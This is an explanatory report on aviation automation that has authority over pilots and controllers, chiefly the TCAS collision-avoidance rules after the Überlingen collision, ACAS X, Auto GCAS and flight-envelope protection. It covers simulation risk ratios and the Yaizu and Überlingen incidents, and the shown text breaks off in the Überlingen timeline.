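# Aviation automation with priority over human judgement: TCAS after Überlingen, automatic ground collision avoidance and flight-envelope protection

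## Who has authority over an aircraft, and how automation can take it

Some automation on modern aircraft has priority, by rule or by design, over the decisions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Three such systems are in wide use. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II, usually shortened to TCAS) detects nearby aircraft by their transponders, the radio units that report an aircraft's identity and altitude, and instructs the crew to climb or descend. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. Flight-envelope protection is flight-control software, common on airliners, that keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and load.

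Engineers and regulators transferred a different kind of authority to each system. TCAS advisories take priority over the controller's instructions, Auto GCAS takes over the controls for a few seconds, and envelope protection leaves the pilot flying but limits what the pilot can command. The evidence for each change also differed in kind and quality. Whether it was good enough depends partly on who held the authority before and how much of it was transferred.

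### Who decides on an ordinary flight

Air traffic controllers do most of the work of keeping airliners apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, defines air traffic control in its *Rules of the Air* (2005) as a service that prevents collisions and maintains an orderly flow of traffic. Controllers do this by issuing clearances, which permit an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, such as a route and an altitude.

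*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by engineers at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes collision-avoidance equipment as the last of several layers of protection. First, eastbound aircraft are assigned odd altitudes and westbound aircraft even ones, which prevents many conflicts. Controllers then separate the remaining traffic. Collision-avoidance equipment acts mostly in the final minute before a predicted impact. Since 1970, jet traffic has grown eightfold, while the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS probably accounts for some of that decline, but radar, transponders and controllers' warning tools improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

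Under ICAO's rules, the pilot in command, normally the captain, has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" and may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. American law has the same principle in *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Otherwise, the pilot does what the controller says. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot who has a clearance must keep to it unless the controller amends it, an emergency exists, or TCAS has ordered a manoeuvre.

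Final authority is therefore a power to depart from the ordinary rules only when following them would be dangerous. The pilot judges when that is the case, and the TCAS rule limited that judgement.

On an ordinary flight, automation helps the crew fly where they have chosen to go. The autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, altitude or route that the crew has selected, and the crew can disconnect it at any time. A flight director calculates similar guidance but only displays it on the instruments, and a pilot follows it by hand.

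### Four arrangements of authority

Automation can have more authority than this, and the amount varies a good deal. The systems in this report use four arrangements: the machine advises the human (advice), a rule requires the human to follow the machine's instructions (obligation), the machine acts unless the human stops it (intervention), or the machine limits what the human can command (limitation).

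When automation gives advice, a person receives a warning or recommendation and weighs it against everything else they know. The first of the two TCAS alerts, the traffic advisory (TA), works this way. It typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. (ACAS is the international name for this class of system, and TCAS is the equipment.) The crew hears "Traffic, traffic", looks for the other aircraft and gets ready. A TA does not require or authorise a manoeuvre. In *ACAS Bulletin 22*, EUROCONTROL describes pilots who ignored a controller's heading or climb instruction after a TA, or after a glance at the traffic display, and reminds crews that they must still follow the controller's instructions at that stage.

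The second alert is the resolution advisory (RA), which tells the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Before 2003, international rules also treated the RA as advice, and manuals differed on whether it took priority over the controller's instructions. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, one crew's manual gave priority to the controller and the other's to TCAS, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

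Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots have had to follow a TCAS resolution advisory (RA), previously treated as advice, even when a controller orders the opposite. The European rule, which Britain has kept and the UK CAA publishes as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception where obeying would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. The American rule, in the eCFR version of July 2026, permits a pilot to deviate from a clearance in response to an RA but does not itself require it.

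The main argument for obliging pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) is that ignoring one can also endanger the other aircraft. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units exchange messages and choose opposite directions, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. This assumes that both crews comply. EUROCONTROL warns that if one pilot ignores the RA, the other aircraft's TCAS may work less well than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS at all. The German investigators of the Überlingen collision, quoted in Flight International, called TCAS "a semi-automatic system" whose design allows for only one procedure after an RA, which is to follow it. On that view, the rules should have required pilots to follow RAs from the start.

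A well-informed pilot could sometimes see that there was no danger when TCAS issued an RA. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, acknowledges that TCAS has no information about what the controller has cleared or what the crew intends. If two aircraft approach adjacent levels quickly, each about to level off as instructed, both crews may get an RA that they regard as a nuisance. EUROCONTROL answers that nobody can sort the needless RAs from the real ones in the seconds available, and that only later analysis of the data can do it reliably. The disagreement is about what a pilot can know in half a minute, and a warning five minutes ahead would change it.

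Under intervention, the machine moves the controls and the human can stop it. Auto GCAS is a clear example. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, waits until very little time remains to avoid a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. The system is mainly meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft is flown into the ground. It can also save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

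AP/FD TCAS, an Airbus function, is harder to classify. Unlike ordinary TCAS, it is connected to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when an RA arrives, it can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, which is intervention. A pilot who prefers to fly by hand follows the flight director instead, and then there is only the obligation to follow the RA. That obligation remains when the autopilot is flying, since IATA and EUROCONTROL instruct the pilot to disconnect it and fly the RA manually if it misses the commanded vertical speed. According to Airbus figures reported by EUROCONTROL, about a third of A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family flew with the function enabled in September 2021.

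The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the smooth airflow over the wing breaks away and lift drops. This is called a stall, and it can happen with the engines running and at any speed if the pilot pulls hard enough. In an aircraft with mechanical controls, cables or hydraulics carry the pilot's pull on the column to the tail without any check on whether it is safe. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick or column sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so engineers can write limits into the software.

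Airbus chose hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed while the protection is active. A pilot who holds the sidestick fully back gets the greatest angle of attack that the software allows. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

### When automation literally overrides the pilot

Only some of these systems override the pilot, although people often describe all of them that way. Auto GCAS does so for a few seconds at a time, and a hard limit does so whenever the pilot demands more than the software permits. A soft limit only makes the pilot work harder to exceed it. With AP/FD TCAS, the autopilot carries out an order that the crew already had a duty to obey, and the crew can take over.

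The phrase "priority over human judgement" does not fit TCAS on its own. Without AP/FD TCAS, the equipment moves no control surface, and a pilot can physically ignore an RA. The only constraint is the rule that pilots must follow RAs, backed by training and the airline's monitoring, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that pilots do not always comply.

TCAS most clearly overrides the air traffic controller. The controller may not know about an RA until the pilot reports it by radio, although some countries now show RAs on the controller's screen. Once the pilot has reported it, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft involved while they deviate from their clearances. The controller can still tell the crew where other traffic is.

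Seeing the other aircraft does not give a pilot authority to disregard an RA. A crew might reasonably think it can judge the gap by eye, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has found that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an RA in that case. EASA rejects this reading in all weather conditions. The crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft, as EUROCONTROL points out, or the right one may be about to move in response to its own RA. The obligation to follow an RA also overrides the ordinary right-of-way rules, under which one of two converging aircraft gives way to the other.

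Pilots keep some discretion. They may refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or terrain take priority over an RA. Responsibility also remains with the pilot in command. Under wording that took effect in 2006, three years after the change on TCAS, nothing in ICAO's rules relieves that pilot of the duty to take whatever action, including RA manoeuvres, will best avert a collision. The same document still defines the equipment as providing "advice to the pilot", which is hard to reconcile with an order to obey. The text supports reading this definition either as a leftover from the years when RAs were treated as advice or as a deliberate choice to keep a human answerable for a decision that the human mostly no longer makes.

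Each arrangement can go wrong in its own way. A mistaken RA does harm only if the crew, or an autopilot the crew is monitoring, carries it out. A mistaken Auto GCAS manoeuvre happens at once, and the pilot has to notice and cancel it, perhaps close to the ground. If a faulty sensor triggers a hard limit, the crew can't override it by using more force on the stick and has to find a way to switch the protection off. An obligation to follow an RA can also fail because pilots disobey it, which is hardly possible with a hard limit. Evidence for the TCAS rule therefore has to cover how pilots behave as well as how the equipment performs, while evidence for a hard limit depends much more on the sensors and software.

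### Main introductions and rule changes

- 1988: The Airbus A320 enters airline service with fly-by-wire controls and hard limits.
- April 1990: Airlines begin to operate TCAS II, in version 6.02.
- 30 December 1993: The United States requires TCAS II on turbine-engined airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Congress had ordered such a mandate after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.
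- 1995: The Boeing 777 enters service with soft limits.
- 29 September 1995: With the FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995), American regulators write into law an existing policy that lets pilots leave a clearance to follow an RA, even without an emergency.
- 1 January 2000: European states begin to require TCAS II on larger airliners, and extend the requirement to smaller ones in 2005.
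- 1 July 2002: Two aircraft with working TCAS collide over Überlingen.
- 2003: ICAO tells pilots to follow an RA even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.
- April 2012: Airbus begins to fit AP/FD TCAS to every new A330, and in February 2017 to every new aircraft of the A320 family.
- 2014: The US Air Force begins to field Auto GCAS on the F-16.
- 1 December 2015: Europe completes its move to TCAS version 7.1, which is better at reversing an RA when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.
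- March 2025: A regulation from the European Commission (2025) takes effect and allows airlines to carry ACAS Xa, the designated successor to TCAS II, in its place.

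## How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre, and what simulations predict

The duty to obey a resolution advisory (RA) is based on a calculation that TCAS repeats every second. The calculation uses only the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft, how fast both are changing, and an assumption about how quickly pilots react. Mid-air collisions are too rare to test it against, so much of the evidence for it comes from simulation.

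### From a radio reply to an order

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders by radio about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and most replies also carry its altitude. TCAS measures direction too inaccurately to order turns, so it only orders changes in vertical speed.

TCAS can detect an aircraft that has no TCAS of its own, provided that aircraft has a working transponder. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both equipped with TCAS, collided while flying towards each other over Mato Grosso in Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew knowing, which prevented the Boeing's TCAS from detecting the jet and put the Embraer's own TCAS on standby. According to EUROCONTROL, all 154 people aboard the Boeing died, and the Embraer landed.

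TCAS times its alerts by seconds to go rather than by distance, an idea that John Morrel of Bendix Aviation proposed in 1956. The FAA, in its booklet on version 7.1, calls this time tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

A second tau is the height difference divided by the vertical closing speed. TCAS normally issues an RA only when both taus are below a threshold at the same time.

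The formula breaks down when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. With a closing speed of 36 knots, two airliners in cruise would be only a third of a nautical mile apart by the time tau fell to 35 seconds, and a slight turn could then bring them together almost at once. TCAS therefore also applies fixed minimums for distance and height difference, whatever the closing speed. The FAA gives these values for version 7.1:

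| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | RA | Minimum distance for RA (nautical miles) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 700 |

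Longer thresholds give crews more time, but they also produce more alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely.

Once another aircraft counts as a threat, TCAS chooses the sense of the RA, upward or downward. It projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach, along with two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. For both, it assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates vertically at 0.25 g and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the sense that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if an RA that doesn't cross it still achieves the separation in the last column.

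TCAS then chooses the weakest RA that still reaches the target, so that it disturbs the flight as little as possible. For a climbing aircraft that may be only "Level off". Pilots ignored most of the first RAs that told a climbing aircraft to descend or a descending one to climb. Version 7.0 therefore began with a milder order when two aircraft converge vertically from well-separated heights.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to detect a threat picks its sense and sends the other a message that restricts it to the opposite one. Occasionally both pick the same sense at the same moment, and the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number then switches.

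TCAS can change an RA as the encounter develops. If the other aircraft's movement defeats the RA, TCAS can strengthen it to a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute. Its calculations then assume that the pilot responds in two and a half seconds at 0.35 g. Once the aircraft have reached the target separation, TCAS weakens the RA to "Level off", so that they depart no further than necessary from their assigned heights. It can also reverse the RA's direction by announcing "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW". When both aircraft have TCAS, it can do this only once in response to a change in their paths.

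### A head-on encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners fly towards each other at 33,000 feet, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" at a distance of about 12 nautical miles, 48 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The RAs follow at about 8.75 nautical miles, with 35 seconds left. Aircraft A gets "Descend" and aircraft B gets "Climb".

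If A's pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, the aircraft starts to descend after five seconds, takes about three more to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and descends steadily for the remaining 27. By the time the two aircraft pass, A is about 710 feet below its starting altitude. The target vertical separation at this altitude is 600 feet, so A's response is enough even if B stays level. If B climbs as ordered, the gap reaches 600 feet after about 18 seconds, and TCAS tells both crews to level off, with each aircraft about 300 feet from its starting altitude.

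If B's pilot instead descends with the same timing as A, perhaps on a controller's instruction, both aircraft lose 710 feet and the vertical gap between them is zero. TCAS can then instruct A to descend faster. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew received that second instruction 14 seconds after the first, according to the German investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The same interval here, followed by a perfect response, would leave A about 300 feet below B, which is half the target. That gap disappears if B also descends faster.

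### Why one pilot's judgement endangers both aircraft

In this example, manoeuvring against the RA removes the whole safety margin, whereas doing nothing removes only part of it. B's descent would keep the aircraft apart if A stayed level. But when both crews have an RA, B's pilot can safely infer only that A's RA is the opposite of B's.

Real encounters had shown this before Überlingen. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which its staff were preparing when that collision happened, describes several. In one, an Airbus A321 climbed through its assigned level after a misunderstanding. Its pilot then obeyed the controller's order to descend, despite an RA to climb, and later said he had thought it better to avoid the other aircraft by eye. That aircraft, a Boeing 737, was descending in response to its own RA. They passed less than two nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart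 vertically.

In another encounter, a Boeing 747 passed a reported 10 metres beneath a DC-10. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending despite an RA to climb, as the airline's procedures then allowed. A violent last-second manoeuvre injured passengers and flight attendants.

In a third, more understandable case, a 737 was already at its maximum certified altitude when it received an RA to climb. The pilot reasonably doubted that it could, wanted to do something, and descended towards an aircraft that was descending as ordered. Another 737 crew in the same position climbed only 100 feet, but this still increased the separation. EUROCONTROL advises crews in such cases to stay level if they cannot climb, and never to descend.

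EUROCONTROL chose these incidents to persuade pilots, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen. They do show that the danger is real, and that having an apparently good reason to disobey does little to reduce it.

A controller who intervenes at this stage has the same difficulty and is working from older information. According to EUROCONTROL's bulletin, radar displays of the time updated every four to ten seconds and gave altitude in steps of 100 feet. If an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly, the displayed altitude could lag 500 feet behind its actual altitude. TCAS updates every second and, with newer transponders, receives altitude in steps of 25 feet.

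The argument from coordination does not apply to every RA. According to EUROCONTROL's later figures, only one of the two aircraft received an RA in 80% of encounters involving TCAS aircraft, and both did in 16%. In most cases, then, a pilot who disobeyed an RA was not acting against a coordinated RA in the other aircraft. But the pilot had no reliable way of knowing this at the time, so a rule that applied only to coordinated encounters would have been hard to follow.

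### Encounter models and the risk ratio

To test TCAS against thousands of near-collisions, engineers have to generate artificial ones. They collect radar tracks of aircraft that came fairly close to each other, describe statistically how those aircraft moved, and create new encounters with the same patterns. A computer simulates each encounter with and without TCAS and counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with TCAS divided by the probability without it, so 0% would mean perfect protection and 100% no benefit.

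Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, built their test on nine months of American radar data, with 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. From the resulting model they drew 500,000 encounters. Their simulated pilots either responded exactly as TCAS assumes or did nothing at all. They also reported earlier results from a model of European airspace. For version 7.1 the risk ratios were:

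| Situation | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores the RA | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS, and its pilot responds | 12.29% | 22.1% |

The European ratios are higher partly because more aircraft in the European model were climbing or descending, which makes their future height harder for TCAS to predict accurately. Between 35% and 55% of its aircraft were level, against 60% to 75% in the American model. Despite its lower ratios, the American model produced about six times as many near-collisions per flight hour, even with both pilots responding, because its aircraft met each other about seven times as often.

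If one pilot ignores an RA, the remaining risk is six times as high in the American model and ten times as high in the European one. The averages only weakly support EUROCONTROL's warning that an aircraft whose crew ignores the RA can be more dangerous to meet than one without TCAS. With version 7.0, the European model gave a remaining risk of 23.1% in both cases, and with version 7.1 the aircraft that ignored its RA was slightly safer to meet. The warning can still be true of particular encounters.

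Espindle and colleagues did not simulate a pilot who flies the opposite of the RA, the case that matters most for Überlingen, so neither column includes one. The evidence on that behaviour consists of geometry, incidents and some European estimates of how often TCAS would fail to cope with it.

TCAS also causes some near-collisions. In the American model with version 7.1, these made up about a fifth of the remaining risk when both pilots responded, and over two-fifths when one did not. *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (Arino, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) called this induced risk "an issue requiring serious consideration", although it found that TCAS reduced risk overall.

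Arino and colleagues estimated a much smaller benefit than the table suggests. They looked at all of European airspace, including aircraft without TCAS and pilots who responded slowly or not at all, and concluded that TCAS cut the risk of collision to about a third. The 98% reduction applies only if every aircraft has TCAS and every pilot responds perfectly. Pilots often respond differently from how TCAS assumes they will, as SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* also notes. Arino and colleagues found that pilots who ignored alerts were almost twice as likely to collide as those who did not. A pilot who always responded slowly could cut the risk by a factor of more than two and a half by responding accurately.

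These findings support training pilots to obey RAs and requiring them to do so. The support is weaker than the 98% figure would provide, because a requirement doesn't ensure that pilots respond perfectly or that the other aircraft has TCAS.

An earlier prediction had also failed in service. Before the American mandate, an analysis of radar data suggested that 90% of RAs would need a height change of less than 300 feet, so responding to one would rarely bring an aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft. Once airlines were using version 6.04a, the FAA's monitoring programme found that pilots flew larger manoeuvres than the designers had calculated were needed. Aircraft often moved much further than 300 feet, which disrupted controllers' work. Version 7.0 was partly a response to this.

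### The missing reversals in version 7.0

Version 7.0 was also the first that could reverse an RA when both aircraft had TCAS, but its rule for doing so had a serious gap. If one crew disobeyed its RA and the two aircraft descended together, staying within 100 feet of each other's altitude, Version 7.0 did not give the obedient crew the obvious instruction to climb. That crew kept following an order that no longer worked.

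European analysts found the problem through modelling in early 2000, according to Espindle and colleagues. In January 2001 a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan after the 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an RA to climb. Late visual manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people. Both aircraft had TCAS version 6.04a, which could not reverse a coordinated RA at all.

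Both aircraft at Überlingen had TCAS version 7.0. The Tupolev's crew descended on the controller's instruction, against an RA to climb. The Boeing's crew descended as TCAS ordered, but the aircraft still collided. A reversal would have told the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew to descend, which they were already doing. Espindle and colleagues say that a reversal might have prompted action to avoid the accident. The BFU lists the Tupolev's manoeuvre among the immediate causes, but not the lack of a reversal.

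It is less certain how dangerous the fault was in general. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) estimated that, 4.7 times per million flight hours, an aircraft in European airspace would experience a late reversal while the other aircraft manoeuvred against its own RA. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that the reversal problem and a second fault, described below, would together cause one collision in Europe every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for a catastrophic equipment hazard.

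At that rate, Europe should have had about three such collisions in the decade after Überlingen. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide mentions eight more occurrences of the reversal problem in the first five years, but no further collision. The estimate was probably too high, but these events are too rare to tell by how much.

Version 7.1 compares an aircraft's movement with what its RA requires. If one crew flies the wrong way and the two aircraft are still converging in height, it reverses the other aircraft's RA. It waits at least ten seconds after the first RA, to give the crew time to obey, and does not reverse in the last four seconds, when a pilot would have little time to respond. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the Boeing's first RA and the collision, so these limits would have left about 22 seconds for a reversal.

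The second fault was that the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" didn't specify which way to adjust. It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. A European study found 15 such cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". This is sometimes a stronger response than the situation requires, but the designers accepted that to make the order clearer.

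The improvement looks small when averaged over all encounters. When one pilot ignored the RA, the American risk ratio fell from 9.85% to 9.61%, and the European one from 23.1% to 20.2%. But in the American model, with one pilot not responding, the new version would prevent 187 near-collisions per billion flight hours and introduce only about six. That is good evidence for the upgrade, but adoption was slow. Engineers proposed the reversal change in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), and the American standards body RTCA approved version 7.1 in June 2008. Europe finished adopting it at the end of 2015, some 15 years after analysts found the fault, and for most of that period the rules required crews to obey equipment with a known defect.

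That defect did not make it safer to disobey an RA. It appeared when one aircraft, with or without TCAS, moved in a way that defeated the other's RA, so better compliance also reduced the danger. The stronger criticism is that the designers and regulators left too little protection for a crew that followed its RA when the other crew made a mistake.

### Near the ground

TCAS stops ordering descents below 1,100 feet above the ground and stops issuing RAs below about 1,000 feet. Traffic advisories continue, but without the spoken alert below about 500 feet. An order to descend so close to the ground could cause a crash. Aircraft near a runway also routinely fly close together, so many alerts there would be unnecessary. Version 6.04a was introduced partly to reduce the nuisance alerts that early versions gave at low altitude.

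The cut-off means that TCAS offers least help where some of the densest traffic is. On 29 January 2025 an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter at a height of about 300 feet. The accident killed 67 people (Skores, 2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*). The preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the airliner's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. By design, it could not issue an RA at that height, so the decision was left to the people involved.

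The NTSB and the FAA have since disagreed about the remedies. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on requiring ADS-B In (Airways Magazine, *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*). ADS-B In equipment receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them in the cockpit. It would give crews better information earlier and still let them choose the manoeuvre.

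Lowering the cut-off for RAs is difficult. The shortest warning TCAS now uses for an RA is 15 seconds. In that time, the standard response moves a level aircraft only about 210 feet, and an airliner on approach must first stop descending. A useful system at 300 feet would need earlier or more accurate predictions, without producing many alerts about aircraft landing normally.

### ACAS X: from written rules to a computed table

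Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and patched them as faults appeared. Since 2009 the FAA has funded a different approach, ACAS X, in which a computer works out in advance the best advisory for each situation.

The designers first build a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. They then assign a very high penalty to a near-collision and lower ones to an unnecessary alert, a reversal or an order to cross the other aircraft's altitude. The computer uses a method called dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each combination of heights, speeds and time remaining, it calculates and stores the average future penalty of every option, including giving no advisory. Each step back is a manageable calculation because the penalties one second later are already known.

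In flight, ACAS X only has to look up which manoeuvre to advise. Its sensors have errors, so it estimates a range of possible positions and speeds for each aircraft and accounts for them all.

The same method can account for uncertainty about how pilots respond. TCAS assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds. A probabilistic model can include pilots who respond sooner, later or not at all, so the computer favours advisories that still work when the response is late. This is more realistic, but the resulting table is only as good as the estimate of how pilots behave.

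In European simulations, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, did better overall than TCAS 7.1, with a risk ratio between 3.7% and 4.2% compared with 4.9%. When one pilot did not follow the RA, ACAS Xa improved safety by about 47%. In 12 million simulated flight hours, it issued 638 RAs, compared with 1,624 for TCAS. Fewer needless RAs should give pilots less reason to distrust the remaining ones, but simulation can't confirm that.

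TCAS was still better in some situations. It was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision-avoidance systems, and ACAS Xa caused more height changes of over 300 feet. ACAS Xa also issued an RA in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the missing cases, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the lack of an RA did not reduce safety in the simulations.

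European rules first allowed ACAS Xa in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed supply. At least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS II, so it will remain the usual system for years. EUROCONTROL expected the technical standard for ACAS Xr, a helicopter version, in autumn 2025.

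ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can order turns as well as climbs and descents, which makes its tables much larger. Researchers at Stanford compressed an early version into small neural networks. Tests can miss wrong answers that a network gives between the tested points, so in 2017 the researchers used a program called Reluplex to check whole ranges of inputs mathematically. They proved, for example, that within specified distances and speeds the networks would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers only the stated property of the network, not a faulty sensor or an encounter outside the specified range.

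## What investigators found when controller and TCAS gave opposite orders

The American simulations left out pilots who fly the opposite of an RA, but two crews did this, one in 2001 and one in 2002. Both times, a controller ordered an aircraft to descend within seconds of a TCAS instruction to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS. The first pair of aircraft missed each other off the Japanese coast, but the second pair collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. Investigators had flight recorders, radar data and TCAS records, so there is little doubt about what happened, but it is less clear which rule these events support.

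### The near-collision off Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission completed the official report in July 2002. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747, flight 907, was climbing away from Tokyo carrying 427 people. A DC-10 of the same airline, flight 958, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 feet carrying 250. A trainee controller, working under a supervisor, was handling both aircraft. When traffic eased after a busy spell with up to 14 aircraft at once, the supervisor began to go over the trainee's earlier work with him, and both forgot about the DC-10.

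The controllers' radar system should have warned them three minutes before the aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. But it could not predict the path of a turning aircraft, and the 747 was in a left turn. The warning came about two and a half minutes late, at 15:54:15, 56 seconds before the aircraft passed each other.

The trainee meant to send the DC-10 down to 35,000 feet, which the supervisor also thought was the best solution. By mistake, the trainee gave the order to flight 907, the 747. Its crew read the order back, and neither controller noticed the wrong flight number. The recording of that reply also picked up the 747's TCAS calling "Climb, climb, climb". TCAS had selected the manoeuvre the trainee had in mind, with the DC-10 going down and the 747 going up, so the two orders conflicted only because he had mixed up the flight numbers.

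The 747's captain heard the RA and kept descending. He had already closed the throttles and started down, and he was afraid the aircraft would stall if he pulled up at that height without enough thrust. He could see the DC-10, and he assumed that the controller knew where all the traffic was and wanted him to pass underneath. The commission added that he was not sufficiently aware of the danger of flying against an RA, partly because his training and manuals had not made it clear. Japan Airlines later explained to its pilots that an aircraft can still climb at high altitude by using spare thrust and trading speed for height.

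The DC-10's crew followed their RA and descended, and when TCAS commanded a faster descent, they extended the speed brakes. For about 15 seconds the recorded altitudes of the two aircraft differed by no more than 100 feet. Meanwhile, the trainee controller twice told the DC-10 to turn right and got no reply. The supervisor took over and told flight 957 to descend, but there was no flight 957 in the area. Seven seconds later she told the 747 to climb, and again nobody answered.

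In the last few seconds both crews flew by eye. The 747's captain pushed the nose down further. The DC-10's pilots pulled up, although their TCAS was still ordering a descent. The commission wanted pilots to follow RAs, but it considered the DC-10 crew's last-moment decision to depart from theirs appropriate.

The commission calculated from radar and TCAS data that the aircraft passed 135 ± 30 metres apart, with a height difference of 40 ± 20 metres. EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin and a press report by Fullbrook (2002) give a miss distance of 10 metres. That figure matches the captain's estimate of the vertical gap, but the calculated distances are better evidence.

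The 747's final dive threw people and drinks trolleys against the cabin ceiling. One trolley broke through the ceiling panels and stayed there until landing. Nine of the 100 injured people were seriously hurt. The commission estimated that about half of the passengers without a fastened seat belt were hurt, compared with 15% of those who had fastened theirs. Vertical acceleration reached minus 0.55 g, enough to lift anyone not strapped in. A standard response to an RA changes vertical acceleration by only about a quarter of a g, so these injuries resulted from avoiding the other aircraft late and by eye.

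The commission recommended that ICAO amend its operating procedures to state explicitly that pilots should comply with RAs, and to warn of the danger of manoeuvring against them. It also wanted ICAO to specify when pilots should tell the controller that they are departing from their clearance. But the commission did not adopt its report until 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

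### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Boeing 757 was a cargo aircraft flying north from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. The Tupolev Tu-154M was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace managed by controllers in Zurich, and their paths crossed at right angles.

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who sat on the right, handled the radio and was in command. A navigator, an engineer and a second copilot with no official duties on this flight sat behind them. In the Boeing, the copilot had just handed over control and left his seat to go to the lavatory. The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from both aircraft's recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory (times are UTC):

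| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Begins to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet, quickly, because of crossing traffic | Instructor tells the captain to descend | |
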